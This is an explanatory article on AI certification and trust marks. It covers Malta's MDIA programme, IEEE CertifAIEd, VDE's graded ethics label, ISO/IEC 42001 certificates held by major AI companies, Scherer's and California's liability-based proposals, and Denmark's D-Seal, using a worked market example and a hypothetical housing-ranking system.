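# AI certification schemes and trust marks: Malta's programme, IEEE CertifAIEd and the case for them

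## What problem is an AI certificate meant to solve?

An AI certification scheme checks an artificial intelligence system, or the people or organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An applicant that meets them receives a certificate and often a trust mark, which is a label or logo shown to the public. Other trades have used certificates for decades. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, cite the EnergyStar label on American appliances, the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management and the CE mark that many products need before they can be sold in the European Union. Certification is newer in AI. Malta's government opened a national programme in 2020, the engineers' association IEEE has built another, and various companies and industry groups offer their own marks. Most of these schemes are voluntary, so they depend on someone being willing to pay for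 a certificate.

A company might offer a city council a certified system for ranking applications for social housing. Cihon and colleagues call the system the object of certification, and the company, which controls the system and asked for the certificate, the applicant. If a consulting firm examined the evidence and a government agency issued the certificate, the firm is the assessor and the agency is the certifier. The council and anyone else who relies on the certificate are the audience. One body can fill several roles. An agency may do its own assessing, and a company may certify its own product, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

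Sources differ on whether a company's statement about its own software counts as certification. The International Accreditation Forum (2021), in *What is certification?*, followed ISO/IEC 17000, which defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". That definition excludes such a statement, but Cihon and colleagues count it as self-certification. An accreditation body may also officially recognise a certifier or assessor as competent, though in most countries certifiers can work without accreditation.

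### What the buyer cannot see

The company knows much more about its software than the council does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which makes it harder for the council to choose a supplier and, after signing the contract, to check whether the supplier is keeping its promises.

No one can tell from a single ranking whether the software places disabled applicants too low, but someone who compared several thousand rankings with the applicants' actual needs might. A quality that outsiders can judge only after many observations or at great cost is called a credence attribute. Cihon and colleagues class fairness, privacy protection and explainability across a wide range of uses as credence attributes. One council has neither the data nor the statisticians to judge them, but a certifier that follows the same software in forty councils has a better chance.

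The council could not learn other facts however long it watched, such as how hard the company tested the software before selling it, or whether the developers followed the ethics code on the company's website. Only someone with inside information can know these things. Such qualities are called Potemkin attributes, after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. Cihon and colleagues took the idea from *The Reliability of Certification* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2005), which studied food labels with claims such as organic farming, animal welfare and fair trade. Those claims describe how a farmer produced the food, and the food itself may not show whether they are true.

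AI systems have many qualities of both kinds, because they are complex and opaque and most users lack the data and expertise to examine them. The boundary between the two kinds is not always sharp, and Cihon and colleagues list security under both. An outsider who attacks a system often enough will learn something about its defences, but little about how the developer guards its own servers.

### An invented market

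Buyers' ignorance also hurts honest sellers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one pay the same price for both, based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality drops and the price falls further.

The same thing can happen with AI systems. In an invented example, half of the sellers are trustworthy and half are not. Buyers value a trustworthy system at 100 and an untrustworthy one at 40. A trustworthy system costs 80 to make and an untrustworthy one 30, so both are worth making. Buyers compete with each other and pay what they expect a system to be worth. If they cannot tell the systems apart, they offer 70, the average of the two values. Trustworthy sellers would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers notice, the price drops to 40, and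 only untrustworthy sellers remain, each making a profit of 10 per sale. The market loses every sale of a trustworthy system, each of which would have created 20 of value, even though no seller has lied.

With many grades of quality, the outcome can be even worse. In Akerlof's own model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. So nobody buys at any price, and the market disappears even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

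Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand works because customers who feel cheated stop buying, but this is less effective for AI because a customer who never discovers a system's bias has no reason to leave. Certification is meant to give buyers the information they lack, and it should matter most for unknown sellers. Elfenbein, studying eBay's British site, found that a "top rated seller" badge was more helpful to sellers with short track records.

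The invented market now gains a trust mark. Applying costs 10, and trustworthy sellers always pass. A seller who fails can still sell without the mark, at 40. If only trustworthy systems carry the mark, buyers pay 100 for a marked system, and a trustworthy seller earns 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, so selling good systems is profitable again.

Whether it lasts depends on *p*, the chance that an untrustworthy applicant passes. Passing raises the seller's price by 60, from 40 to 100, so an application brings in 60*p* on average and costs 10. If *p* is below one in six, untrustworthy sellers would lose money by applying, so they don't apply.

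Suppose instead that all the untrustworthy sellers apply. There are then *p* untrustworthy systems with the mark for every trustworthy one, and a marked system is worth (100 + 40*p*) / (1 + *p*) on average. Trustworthy sellers need at least 90 to cover their production cost and the fee. The average falls to 90 when *p* is one in five. Above that rate, the certified price is below 90, trustworthy sellers leave again, and the mark is worth nothing. At pass rates between one in six and one in five, only some of the untrustworthy sellers apply. For example, at a pass rate of two in eleven, half of them apply, the certified price settles at 95, and the mark survives even though a few untrustworthy systems carry it.

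The example favours certification in that the market had collapsed without it. If eight in ten sellers were trustworthy instead, buyers would offer 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 for an unmarked system, and everybody would trade. Even then, if a mark based on an error-free examination were introduced, trustworthy sellers would apply for it, because they would receive 90 after the fee rather than 88. Once they had all applied, the same systems would be sold as before, but with 10 spent on certifying each trustworthy one. If the fee covers real work by assessors, the average gain per system drops from 18 to 10. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim reached a similar result in a more general economic model, in which certification can lower total welfare when it is costly or imperfect, and the cost alone can be enough.

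### The argument of Cihon and colleagues

The fullest statement of the case for AI certificates is still a 2021 paper by four researchers, including Seth Baum, which applies management research on older certificates to AI. Its main claim is that a certificate gives outsiders information they could not get themselves, and gives insiders a reason to improve because they can now get credit for good practice. In *AI Certification*, a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, Baum wrote that the team believed theirs was the first research study of the subject.

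Cihon and colleagues found their cases through internet searches, social media, colleagues and the references in other documents. They settled on seven programmes and proposals:

- the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI
- IEEE's programme, then under development
- Malta's programme
- a "Turing Certification" that Australia's Chief Scientist had proposed
- a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada
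- Finland's free online course *Elements of AI*
- a Danish label for IT security and responsible use of data

The paper drew on public documents and used three interviews to fill gaps. This was limited evidence, and there was little practice to observe. The Australian scheme was only a proposal, the Canadian course had not yet run, and Malta had received no applications. Only the Finnish course, which taught beginners, had attracted many people, with more than 500,000 signed up.

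Certification can fail in two ways, on their account. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certifier gives the mark to housing software that does not meet the criteria, or refuses it to software that does. The pass rate *p* in the invented market measures an error of this kind. Means-ends decoupling is harder to see because the certificate is accurate. The software meets every criterion, but meeting the criteria does not achieve the scheme's purpose. A rule may require a particular dataset that was the most diverse available when the committee met but no longer is. A performance standard may push developers towards systems that use more energy, or a rigid checklist may keep them from a better solution that its drafters had not thought of. This second failure cannot occur in the invented market, because "trustworthy" there means whatever buyers value.

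To reduce inaccurate certificates, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated, ideally continuous, assessment by qualified and independent assessors who gather their own evidence as well as reading what the applicant sends. They also say the process should be light enough not to deter good applicants, and that failing should seriously harm an applicant's reputation or sales.

The invented market shows why the last two recommendations depend on each other. At a fee of 10, a certified trustworthy seller earns 10, the same as an untrustworthy seller earns without the mark, so nobody has a reason to improve. Halving the fee raises the trustworthy seller's earnings to 15, but it also tempts more untrustworthy sellers to apply. With no penalty for failure, the examination must then pass fewer than one in twelve of them to keep them all out. If the certifier publishes failures and a seller who fails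 loses its uncertified trade too, an untrustworthy applicant risks its profit of 10 as well as the fee. The examination can then pass up to three in fourteen before applying becomes profitable for them.

To keep criteria from going out of date, Cihon and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert body, a clause that ends the programme unless someone updates it, and a research budget. They would also emphasise things that date more slowly, such as ethics training for developers. They advise schemes to consult widely and to tailor criteria to particular sectors and uses, and they criticise most of the programmes they reviewed for treating AI as one technology.

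They then rated four types of scheme for feasibility and for how well each avoids the two failures. In the table below, "coupling" means the opposite of decoupling, so a high rating is better.

| Type of scheme | Feasibility | Symbol-substance coupling | Means-ends coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification of AI systems | High | Low | Medium |
| Third-party certification of AI systems | Medium | High in the paper's table, medium in its text | Medium |
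| Third-party certification of individuals | Medium | Low | Low |
| Third-party certification of organisations | Medium | High | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgments based on comparing the seven programmes with the management literature. Self-certification is easy to set up but lacks credibility. Certificates for individuals score worst because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly and nobody has a good test of moral character. Certificates for organisations score better on accuracy because auditors already know how to examine data security and management.

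The paper gives two different ratings for symbol-substance coupling in third-party certification of systems, the type that the housing software would carry. The summary table rates it "High", but the text rates it "medium". The text explains that outside assessors can check claims and demand can drive real change, but assessment and enforcement may both fall short in practice. The paper gives no argument for "High", so "medium" is the safer reading.

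Each of the seven programmes certified systems, people or organisations. Several also examined how AI was developed, but none certified the development process itself. This gap matters because the Potemkin attributes that are hardest to verify are facts about process. Cihon and colleagues hoped that early work at ISO, the international standards body, would fill it, and ISO has since published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001.

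They were also doubtful about certifying AI that reaches or exceeds human-level intelligence in many domains. They worried less about measurement than about an assessor finding a fault after humans had lost the power to correct it. Certification would have to help earlier, while people are still in control, for instance by showing rival developers that each is taking precautions. If governments were the developers, an international regime similar to weapons inspection might provide that assurance.

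### Liability in place of demand

Most of the schemes in the 2021 paper depend on customers who want certified systems, and Cihon and colleagues add that customers must want *good* certification. In the housing example, biased software would harm the applicants, but the council is the customer, and a council that cares mainly about price may see no reason to pay extra for a mark.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer sketched a statute under which an expert agency would certify AI systems as safe for commercial sale. The agency would publish its standards, which might cover the risk of physical harm, goal alignment and mechanisms for human control. Applicants would run safety tests and submit the results, along with the complete source code and a description of every environment in which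 they had tested the system. The agency would then run its own tests. It could limit a certificate to certain settings, or to use with certain safety procedures.

Companies could still sell uncertified AI, but they would face greater liability in court. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone designed, made or operated it without proper care. For an uncertified system, liability would be strict, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, which means the victim could collect the whole sum from any one company in the chain, from developer to operator, and that company would have to recover what it could from the others. Distributors and operators would therefore have their own reason to examine an uncertified product carefully. Anyone who modified a certified system beyond what the agency had approved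 would lose the protection from that point on, and a court would decide in a pretrial hearing whether a modification had gone that far.

A victim who had won in court could claim any unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency if every company behind the certified system was insolvent. The agency would publish a report after each successful negligence suit over a certified design, much as American investigators do after air accidents. Strict liability would not apply to testing under the agency's rules, or to most programs already in commercial use a year before the law.

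Scherer raises some of the best objections himself. The few people who understand a new technology can earn more in industry than at an agency, and experts on today's AI may misjudge the next kind. "Artificial intelligence" is hard to define, yet the agency's jurisdiction would depend on the definition; he would let the agency write it and the legislature ratify it. Federal rules take so long to make that a rule may come after the harm has occurred or the product is obsolete. He also concedes that, if AI poses a catastrophic risk, something closer to drug approval might be necessary, with no product sold until the agency approves it. Cihon and colleagues make a related point about relying on liability to keep self-certification honest. Liability applies only after a first harm, which in high-risk uses could already be a catastrophe.

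The agency may also certify a dangerous system by mistake. The maker then benefits from the lighter liability rule, and the victim has to prove that the maker was careless in building a product few outsiders can understand. The fund does not help with this because it pays only victims who have already won their case. Small developers who cannot afford certification face strict liability for the full damage, which may keep them out of the market almost as surely as a ban would.

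California has come close to trying a version of this. In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have given developers civil immunity for harm from AI certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). That went well beyond Scherer, who would have left negligence claims open. By May the immunity had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume a certified developer had been careful until the other side showed otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should vouch for companies'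 good faith. The bill became law in September 2026 under the title "Independent verification organizations", as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent, third-party assessment of those risks.

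## How do Malta, IEEE and the AI Ethics Impact Group assess an AI system?

Malta's programme grew out of laws about blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. In 2018 Malta created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority and passed the *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act*, which let the authority certify "innovative technology arrangements". At first these were distributed ledgers and smart contracts, which are programs on a ledger that carry out an agreement automatically. On 3 October 2019 the authority published draft rules extending the scheme to AI and gave the public about four weeks to comment. The AI programme opened in summer 2020. A legal notice that year extended the authority's powers to other software used in risky or critical areas, according to MaltaCEOs.mt's *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*.

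The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) defined AI broadly. Software qualified if its logic was based on data sets and it did at least one of four things, such as adapting to data or predicting results for new inputs. Accepted techniques included deep learning, expert systems and k-means clustering, an old method of sorting data into groups. The software for ranking social housing applicants would easily have qualified.

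### One application in Malta

If the company behind that software had applied under the 2019 rules, it would have started with a blueprint, a document describing the system's purpose, how it works, how it fails and its limits. The authority wanted to know which algorithm the company used, how large the training data set was, how accurate the results were and how the software would react to unexpected circumstances. The blueprint also defined what the certificate would cover. The company might have submitted the ranking engine for certification and left out the website where people apply for housing.

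The authority examined the owners as well as the software. Directors and anyone with more than 25% of the shares had to complete a "fit and proper" questionnaire, and a foreign company needed a resident agent in Malta. The company also submitted its business model and the non-refundable first part of the fee. If this was satisfactory, the authority issued a letter of intent, which could list problems for the company to solve before certification.

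The technical examination began only then. The company picked a systems auditor from the authority's public register to assess the system. The authority, which was the certifier, had to confirm that the auditor was competent to examine that particular system. Under the guidelines, both sides were to consider the auditor's independence. The audit had to follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts, according to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *MDIA certifies its fifth Systems Auditor*.

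A system that was not yet live, or had run for less than six months, needed a Type 1 audit before certification and a Type 2 audit around six months after launch. A system that had run for longer went straight to the Type 2 audit. In assurance work generally, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, and a new system has no such period to examine. After the first Type 2 audit, the company needed another every year.

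The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) gave the auditor more than fifty objectives to check. Most would be familiar to anyone who has audited an ordinary IT system, such as background checks on staff, control of passwords, tested recovery plans and restricted access to server rooms. A few bore more directly on AI:

- The company had to keep a register linking each function in the blueprint to the code behind it, and test that the code did what the blueprint described.
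- It had to document the quality and source of its data.
- It had to monitor harm to users and third parties.
- It had to publish the ethical risks that affected outsiders, along with its measures against them.

An audit of this kind can uncover qualities that are only for show, such as how thoroughly the company tested its software. It is less informative about fairness, because the company set much of the standard itself. For example, the objective for the system's output was to be complete and accurate enough to meet the company's own commitments. MaltaCEOs.mt illustrates the purpose of certification with a button marked "transact". The certificate gives assurance that pressing the button carries out the transaction described in the blueprint.

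If the housing company's blueprint promised that 80% of the system's rankings would match a caseworker's, an auditor could check whether they did. The guidelines set no numerical limit on how far disabled applicants could rank below others with the same needs. They did require the system to comply with Malta's ethical AI framework, and the authority could refuse to certify a system that did not, but companies seeking certification could argue for exceptions.

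### The administrator, the harness and the forensic node

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority required every certified system to have a technical administrator, a person or firm registered with the authority. Under its guidelines, the software needed built-in features that let the administrator step in if the system caused a user material loss or materially broke the law. If the administrator had no good reason for failing to act, the authority could intervene. The rule makes sense for smart contracts, which nobody may otherwise be able to stop.

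The administrator's duty to intervene fits the housing case less well, because the council is the user and a family that the software wrongly places at the bottom of the list may not count as one. If the family is not a user, the duty would depend on whether the ranking broke the law. The authority could also relax the requirement where the technology made intervention difficult, as long as the certificate and the terms of service disclosed this.

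The second safeguard was the harness, which the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019) describes as software that checks whether inputs, outputs and other behaviour stay within expected limits and triggers a fallback when they do not. Applicants could leave it out if they explained why and described other precautions. The authority did not intend the harness to replace human checks.

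A harness is better at catching breakdowns than bias. Suppose the housing software scores each applicant's need from 0 to 100. The harness would stop a score of 900, but it would let through a score of 55 for a disabled applicant who should have scored 70, because 55 is an ordinary score. The company could also use the harness to screen data for bias before training the model on it, which might catch the cause of the error if the company knew what to look for.

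The forensic node kept a continuous log of the system's activity on a computer in Malta, and national authorities could ask to see it. A company that could not build a node had to explain why and find another tamperproof way to store the information in Malta in real time. The log may have been the most useful of the three safeguards for detecting bias, since it would give an investigator all the rankings, though not necessarily the applicants' actual needs. A council abroad would have had to accept that records about its residents' housing applications might be stored in Malta.

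If the audit went well, the company received a certificate valid for two years. It had to display the certificate where users could read it, and the authority added the system to its public register. A change of technical administrator or major shareholder needed the authority's approval in advance. For a change to the software, the company had to notify the authority within 30 days and supply confirmations from the auditor and the administrator. It was not supposed to make the change without those confirmations.

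That procedure suits software that changes a few times a year. If it also covered retraining, a company that retrains its model every week would constantly need its auditor. The guidelines were unclear on whether it did. They classed alterations to data and training sets as material changes, but their list of changes requiring notification mentioned only software.

### What became of the Maltese scheme

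Cihon and colleagues thought the design was promising because a dedicated regulator made the scheme feasible and its approval of auditors reduced the risk of inaccurate certificates. They also liked that each certificate applied to one system in one use and covered the organisation and a responsible person. They were less sure that the harness would prevent failures, or that anyone would benefit from ethics disclosures in the terms of service. Nobody had applied for certification by May 2021, when they published these views.

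The scheme relied on government purchasers, businesses and consumers to ask for certified systems. The authority had hoped for help from other regulators, and recommended that each one, such as the financial regulator, decide whether to require certification for a licence in its sector. Without such a requirement, a company had to pay for yearly audits, a registered administrator and a permanent log before it knew whether any customer would pay more for a certified system.

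The authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, was more optimistic. He told Camilleri Clarke, in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, that "more and more businesses" were asking for certification, but gave no numbers. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report 2022* shows that revenue from the authority's own operations fell from €108,500 in 2021 to €20,000 in 2022, when its government subsidy was €2.4 million. The accounts do not separate certification fees from other earnings. The report also presents a planned new framework as a way to extend certification beyond distributed ledgers, two years after the AI programme opened.

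No full certificate for an AI system appears in that report, in the authority's 2025 *Annual Report & Financial Statements* or on its *Recognitions* page. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the Maltese programme as "Inactive – initiative complete". The entry is not wholly reliable, since it classifies the programme as a university degree and fellowship programme, but the authority's own publications also show that the authority has moved on from it.

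The successor is the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, which is open to any software and has four levels. Level 0 is a self-assessment and earns an acknowledgment. Level 1 is a supervised testing programme known as the sandbox, and Level 2 is a technology review. Both earn a "Mark of Credit". Only Level 3, called technology assurance, leads to a certificate. Applicants choose what the assessment covers, so someone who sees a Mark of Credit has to look up both the level and the list of controls to know what it means.

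For example, on 16 April 2026 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority awarded a Level 1 *Mark of Credit* (2026) to the environment ministry's Smart Utilities AI Pilot Project. The mark covers four control objectives, which do not include accuracy: data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures, and alignment with the ethical AI framework. The authority had found that any remaining problems were minor or non-critical, and it added that the mark is not a licence, authorisation or regulatory approval to operate.

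The cover and the accompanying letter disagree on how long the mark is valid. The cover gives 1 January to 31 December 2026, while the letter gives one year from the date of issue, which would run to April 2027. In 2022 the authority oversaw a €4 million programme of six public AI pilots, one of them in energy utilities. If Smart Utilities is that pilot, the authority assessed a project from its own programme, which raises a question about its independence.

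The new framework has at least attracted a modest number of applicants. The authority counted ten applications in its sandbox during 2025; three finished the programme and one withdrew. Developers can enter the sandbox while still building a product, when changes are cheaper than after a failed audit.

### IEEE's route from ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

IEEE started its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) in 2018 and completed the first phase by March 2020. The work covered transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. IEEE considered what promotes or obstructs each one and turned the results into recommendations. In the housing software, for instance, good documentation might promote transparency, and a supplier's insistence on trade secrecy might obstruct it.

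When Cihon and colleagues reviewed ECPAIS in 2021, IEEE planned for developers to work through the recommendations as a checklist and receive a quality mark. Another organisation would assess the applications, but nobody had decided whether an auditor would verify them. The reviewers urged IEEE either to require audits or to create enough consumer demand that developers would take the checklist seriously. They also wanted separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, because a single mark could hide a weakness in one of them. As far as they knew, IEEE had never run a certification programme for whole systems.

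ECPAIS became IEEE CertifAIEd, which added privacy to the existing criteria for transparency, accountability and bias. In the housing case, the transparency criteria cover whether applicants and council staff can find out how the software reached a ranking, and the accountability criteria cover who must answer for it. The bias criteria cover unfair differences between groups, and the privacy criteria cover the treatment of applicants' personal information. Assessors authorised by IEEE examine the product, and the decision to award the mark is a separate step.

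Suppose a transparency requirement obliged the council to tell applicants that a computer had ranked them. A written policy would prove only that the council meant to do so. An assessor might also want to see the notice itself, when applicants receive it, and records of how staff dealt with people who asked for an explanation.

IEEE also issues CertifAIEd certificates to individuals. A consultant who holds one has shown that she knows the subject, but the products she works on still need their own assessment. The City of Vienna has obtained a product certificate. Like the Maltese ministry, Vienna is a public body, so its certificate serves to reassure residents rather than to help a seller convince a buyer, as in the invented market.

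### Grades in place of a pass

The AI Ethics Impact Group is a group of researchers in Germany led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. Its *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed a label modelled on the European energy label for household appliances. An AI system would receive a grade from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

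Nobody can measure a value such as transparency directly, so the AI Ethics Impact Group broke each value down into criteria, indicators and observables, a method called VCIO. One criterion for transparency is that the developer discloses where the data came from. An indicator turns the criterion into a question, such as whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For the housing software, the best answer might be that the developer keeps a complete record, the next best that only a data supplier has one, and the worst that no record exists.

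The answers are then combined into one grade. In an invented assessment with four questions about transparency, the housing software gets A, A and B for its documentation and G for the last question, because nobody can tell applicants why they ranked where they did. With A as 1 and G as 7, the average is 2.75, which rounds to a C. If the overall grade is the lowest of the four, the software gets a G. Averaging lets good documentation make up for the missing explanation, and applicants may reasonably object to that.

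A pass-or-fail mark has the same difficulty but hides it from the buyer. If the pass line were at C, the averaged result would earn the housing software the same mark as a product with straight As, and its maker would have little reason to improve it. Grades show the difference and reward improvement at every step, but they are harder to assign, because an assessor who can tell good systems from bad ones may not be able to tell a B from a C. Malta's four levels measure how closely the authority examined a product, not how well the product did, so they can't take the place of grades.

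A council cannot tell from the grades alone what is good enough, and a system with a G could still carry the label. The group therefore combined the label with a risk classification based on how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. Housing software would rank high on both, since applicants often have no alternative. A regulator might require at least a B for transparency from housing software and accept an E from a program that recommends music.

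In 2022, VDE developed the method into a published specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which provides a common way to describe how trustworthy an AI system is. Like the original label, it sets no minimum, so a council that wants one has to write it into the contract.

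## What do other AI labels and certificates check, and who holds them?

VDE's specification describes a single AI system, whereas certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI. Several of the largest AI companies now hold this certificate. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, IEC, published the management system standard in December 2023. It fills much of the gap in process certification that Cihon and colleagues noted in 2021.

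### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

The consulting firm KPMG (2025) describes an AI management system as the policies, processes and controls with which an organisation governs its AI. To have one certified, the housing company would first need an AI policy backed by its top managers, and named people responsible for carrying it out. It would then list the risks of its software and decide how to treat each one. In a separate impact assessment, it would consider how the software could affect individuals, groups and society. This assessment can reveal harms that the risk list misses, because a wrong ranking may leave a disabled applicant without a home even if the company loses nothing.

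An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing, suppliers and information for users. The company compares its measures with the list and records a reason for each control it leaves out. The standard does not mandate specific AI controls, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Two certified companies may therefore test for bias in different ways, and one may test far more thoroughly than the other.

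The company must also audit itself, and its managers must review the results, before it can get a certificate. The outside audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, she interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented process. She might pick three recent updates to the ranking model and ask for the results of the bias tests that the company's own rules require before each release. If nobody ran the tests, she records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but a plan for correction is normally enough for a minor one.

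The auditor does not rank the housing applicants herself, so, like Malta's auditors, she learns more about the company's testing than about whether the rankings are fair.

A certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, a shorter check on parts of the system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passed its first one in November 2025 with no findings. Auditors checked Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, in March 2026 and recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, according to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*. Press reports such as Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* call this a recertification. Collab365 also calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year cycle better because Microsoft first had the product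 certified in 2025.

A clean result means that the auditors found no breach in the records they sampled. EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certified Google Cloud under the older quality standard ISO 9001, warns on the certificate that the certificate gives no assurance about the organisation's performance, because such audits rely on samples. The certificate also does not authorise anyone to label products or services. Certifiers of AI management systems work under the same general rules, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The housing company could therefore advertise its certified management system, but it could not put the mark on the software as if an auditor had approved the rankings.

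Certifying the process has a practical advantage over Malta's approach, where an auditor had to confirm each material change to the software. A process certificate can keep up with products that change every few weeks, but only because it does not depend on how any particular version behaves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, ran mainly on one family of models when Microsoft first certified it. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* reports that a year later it used several, under the same management system.

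### Which AI developers hold the certificate

The applicant proposes which activities and products the management system covers, and the certificate states this scope. If the housing company also sold a chatbot for tenants, it could seek certification for just the team behind the chatbot. A council that saw only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the company's website would not know that the ranking software had been left out.

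AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and describes itself as the first major cloud provider to announce one. Google Cloud followed in December with *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic in January (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft added two more products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, in July 2025. The table shows what each company has had certified. The full Microsoft list comes from CentrumXP, a Polish technology site.

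| Company | Products or activities |
|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, Amazon Transcribe |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | The company's AI management system |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio, Dragon Copilot, Dragon Copilot for radiologists, Copilot Health, Microsoft Foundry, Security Copilot |

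Anthropic's announcement names no products. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers questions about the consumer versions to another page. To find out whether the certificate covers a particular version of Claude, a reader has to check the certificate itself, which Anthropic provides through its trust centre.

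OpenAI's own pages list no certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Its *Trust Portal* lists certificates for information security and privacy, including ISO 27001 and 27701. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a chart from July, shows that ChatGPT Enterprise is covered under all three of the main audit frameworks and ChatGPT Business under only two. The lack of an AI management certificate means that buyers cannot use that certificate to compare OpenAI with its rivals, but it is not evidence that OpenAI manages its AI worse than they do.

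Organisations that only use AI can apply too, according to the scope statement for a companion standard from IEC (2025). The council could therefore have its own handling of the housing software certified, including how caseworkers review the rankings. That would cover what a supplier's certificate leaves out. Collab365 points out that Microsoft's certificate, for example, does not cover how customers set up Copilot or which files they let it read.

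The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is harder to establish. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual survey, covers sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It reports 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

### Who checks the certifiers

Schellman, an audit firm that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States had accredited as a certification body, certified Anthropic. Microsoft used another accredited certifier, Mastermind, for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Accreditation matters more in a new field than in an old one, because thousands of auditors can check whether a factory calibrates its instruments but far fewer can tell a sensible bias test from a pointless one.

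In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers themselves. It adds AI-specific auditing requirements to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). Because the market is new, it also sets competence criteria for certifiers' staff, according to the British Standards Institution (BSI) edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). In its announcement, BSI spoke of preventing a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest, since it sells both standards and certification, and its certified clients include KPMG's Australian firm.

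The first certificates for AWS, Google and Anthropic predate ISO/IEC 42006. Their certifiers had the general rules and the accreditor's requirements to follow. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now includes ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, so later audits by certifiers ANAB accredits should be more consistent. Accreditation is optional, so a buyer who wants the benefit of the newer rules has to check the certificate for the accreditor's name.

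### Denmark's seal for companies

The Danish D-Seal (*D-mærket*) also certifies companies rather than products, but it is meant for much smaller firms. It covers IT security and responsible use of data, with AI as one subject among several. Its backers are the Danish Industry Foundation, three business associations and the Danish Consumer Council, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. When the seal launched in 2021, Invest in Denmark's *Denmark is launching new labelling program for IT-security* described it as a key part of the national AI strategy.

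The number of requirements depends on a company's size, business model and use of data, and on how much it affects people. *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse*, by the scheme's director, Jensen (2021), set out eight main criteria, which break down into more detailed criteria and then into concrete tasks. Companies in the lowest group had to meet seventeen detailed criteria, such as regular backups, staff training and a plan for IT emergencies. The criteria on suppliers, privacy by design, AI and data ethics applied to these companies only where relevant to their activities.

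Even the lowest group had to keep an overview of where they used algorithms and AI. A web shop might discover in this way that its software already used AI to recommend products. For companies to which the AI criterion applied in full, it had three parts:

- human oversight, the ability to intervene, and transparency
- the quality of data and models
- building these requirements into the development process

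The housing company would presumably have to meet all three, because its software affects who gets a home. According to the OECD, UNIwise, a Danish company that runs an online exam platform and was developing a product with AI, could reuse much of its ISO 27001 paperwork for the seal but had to write a formal policy on data ethics.

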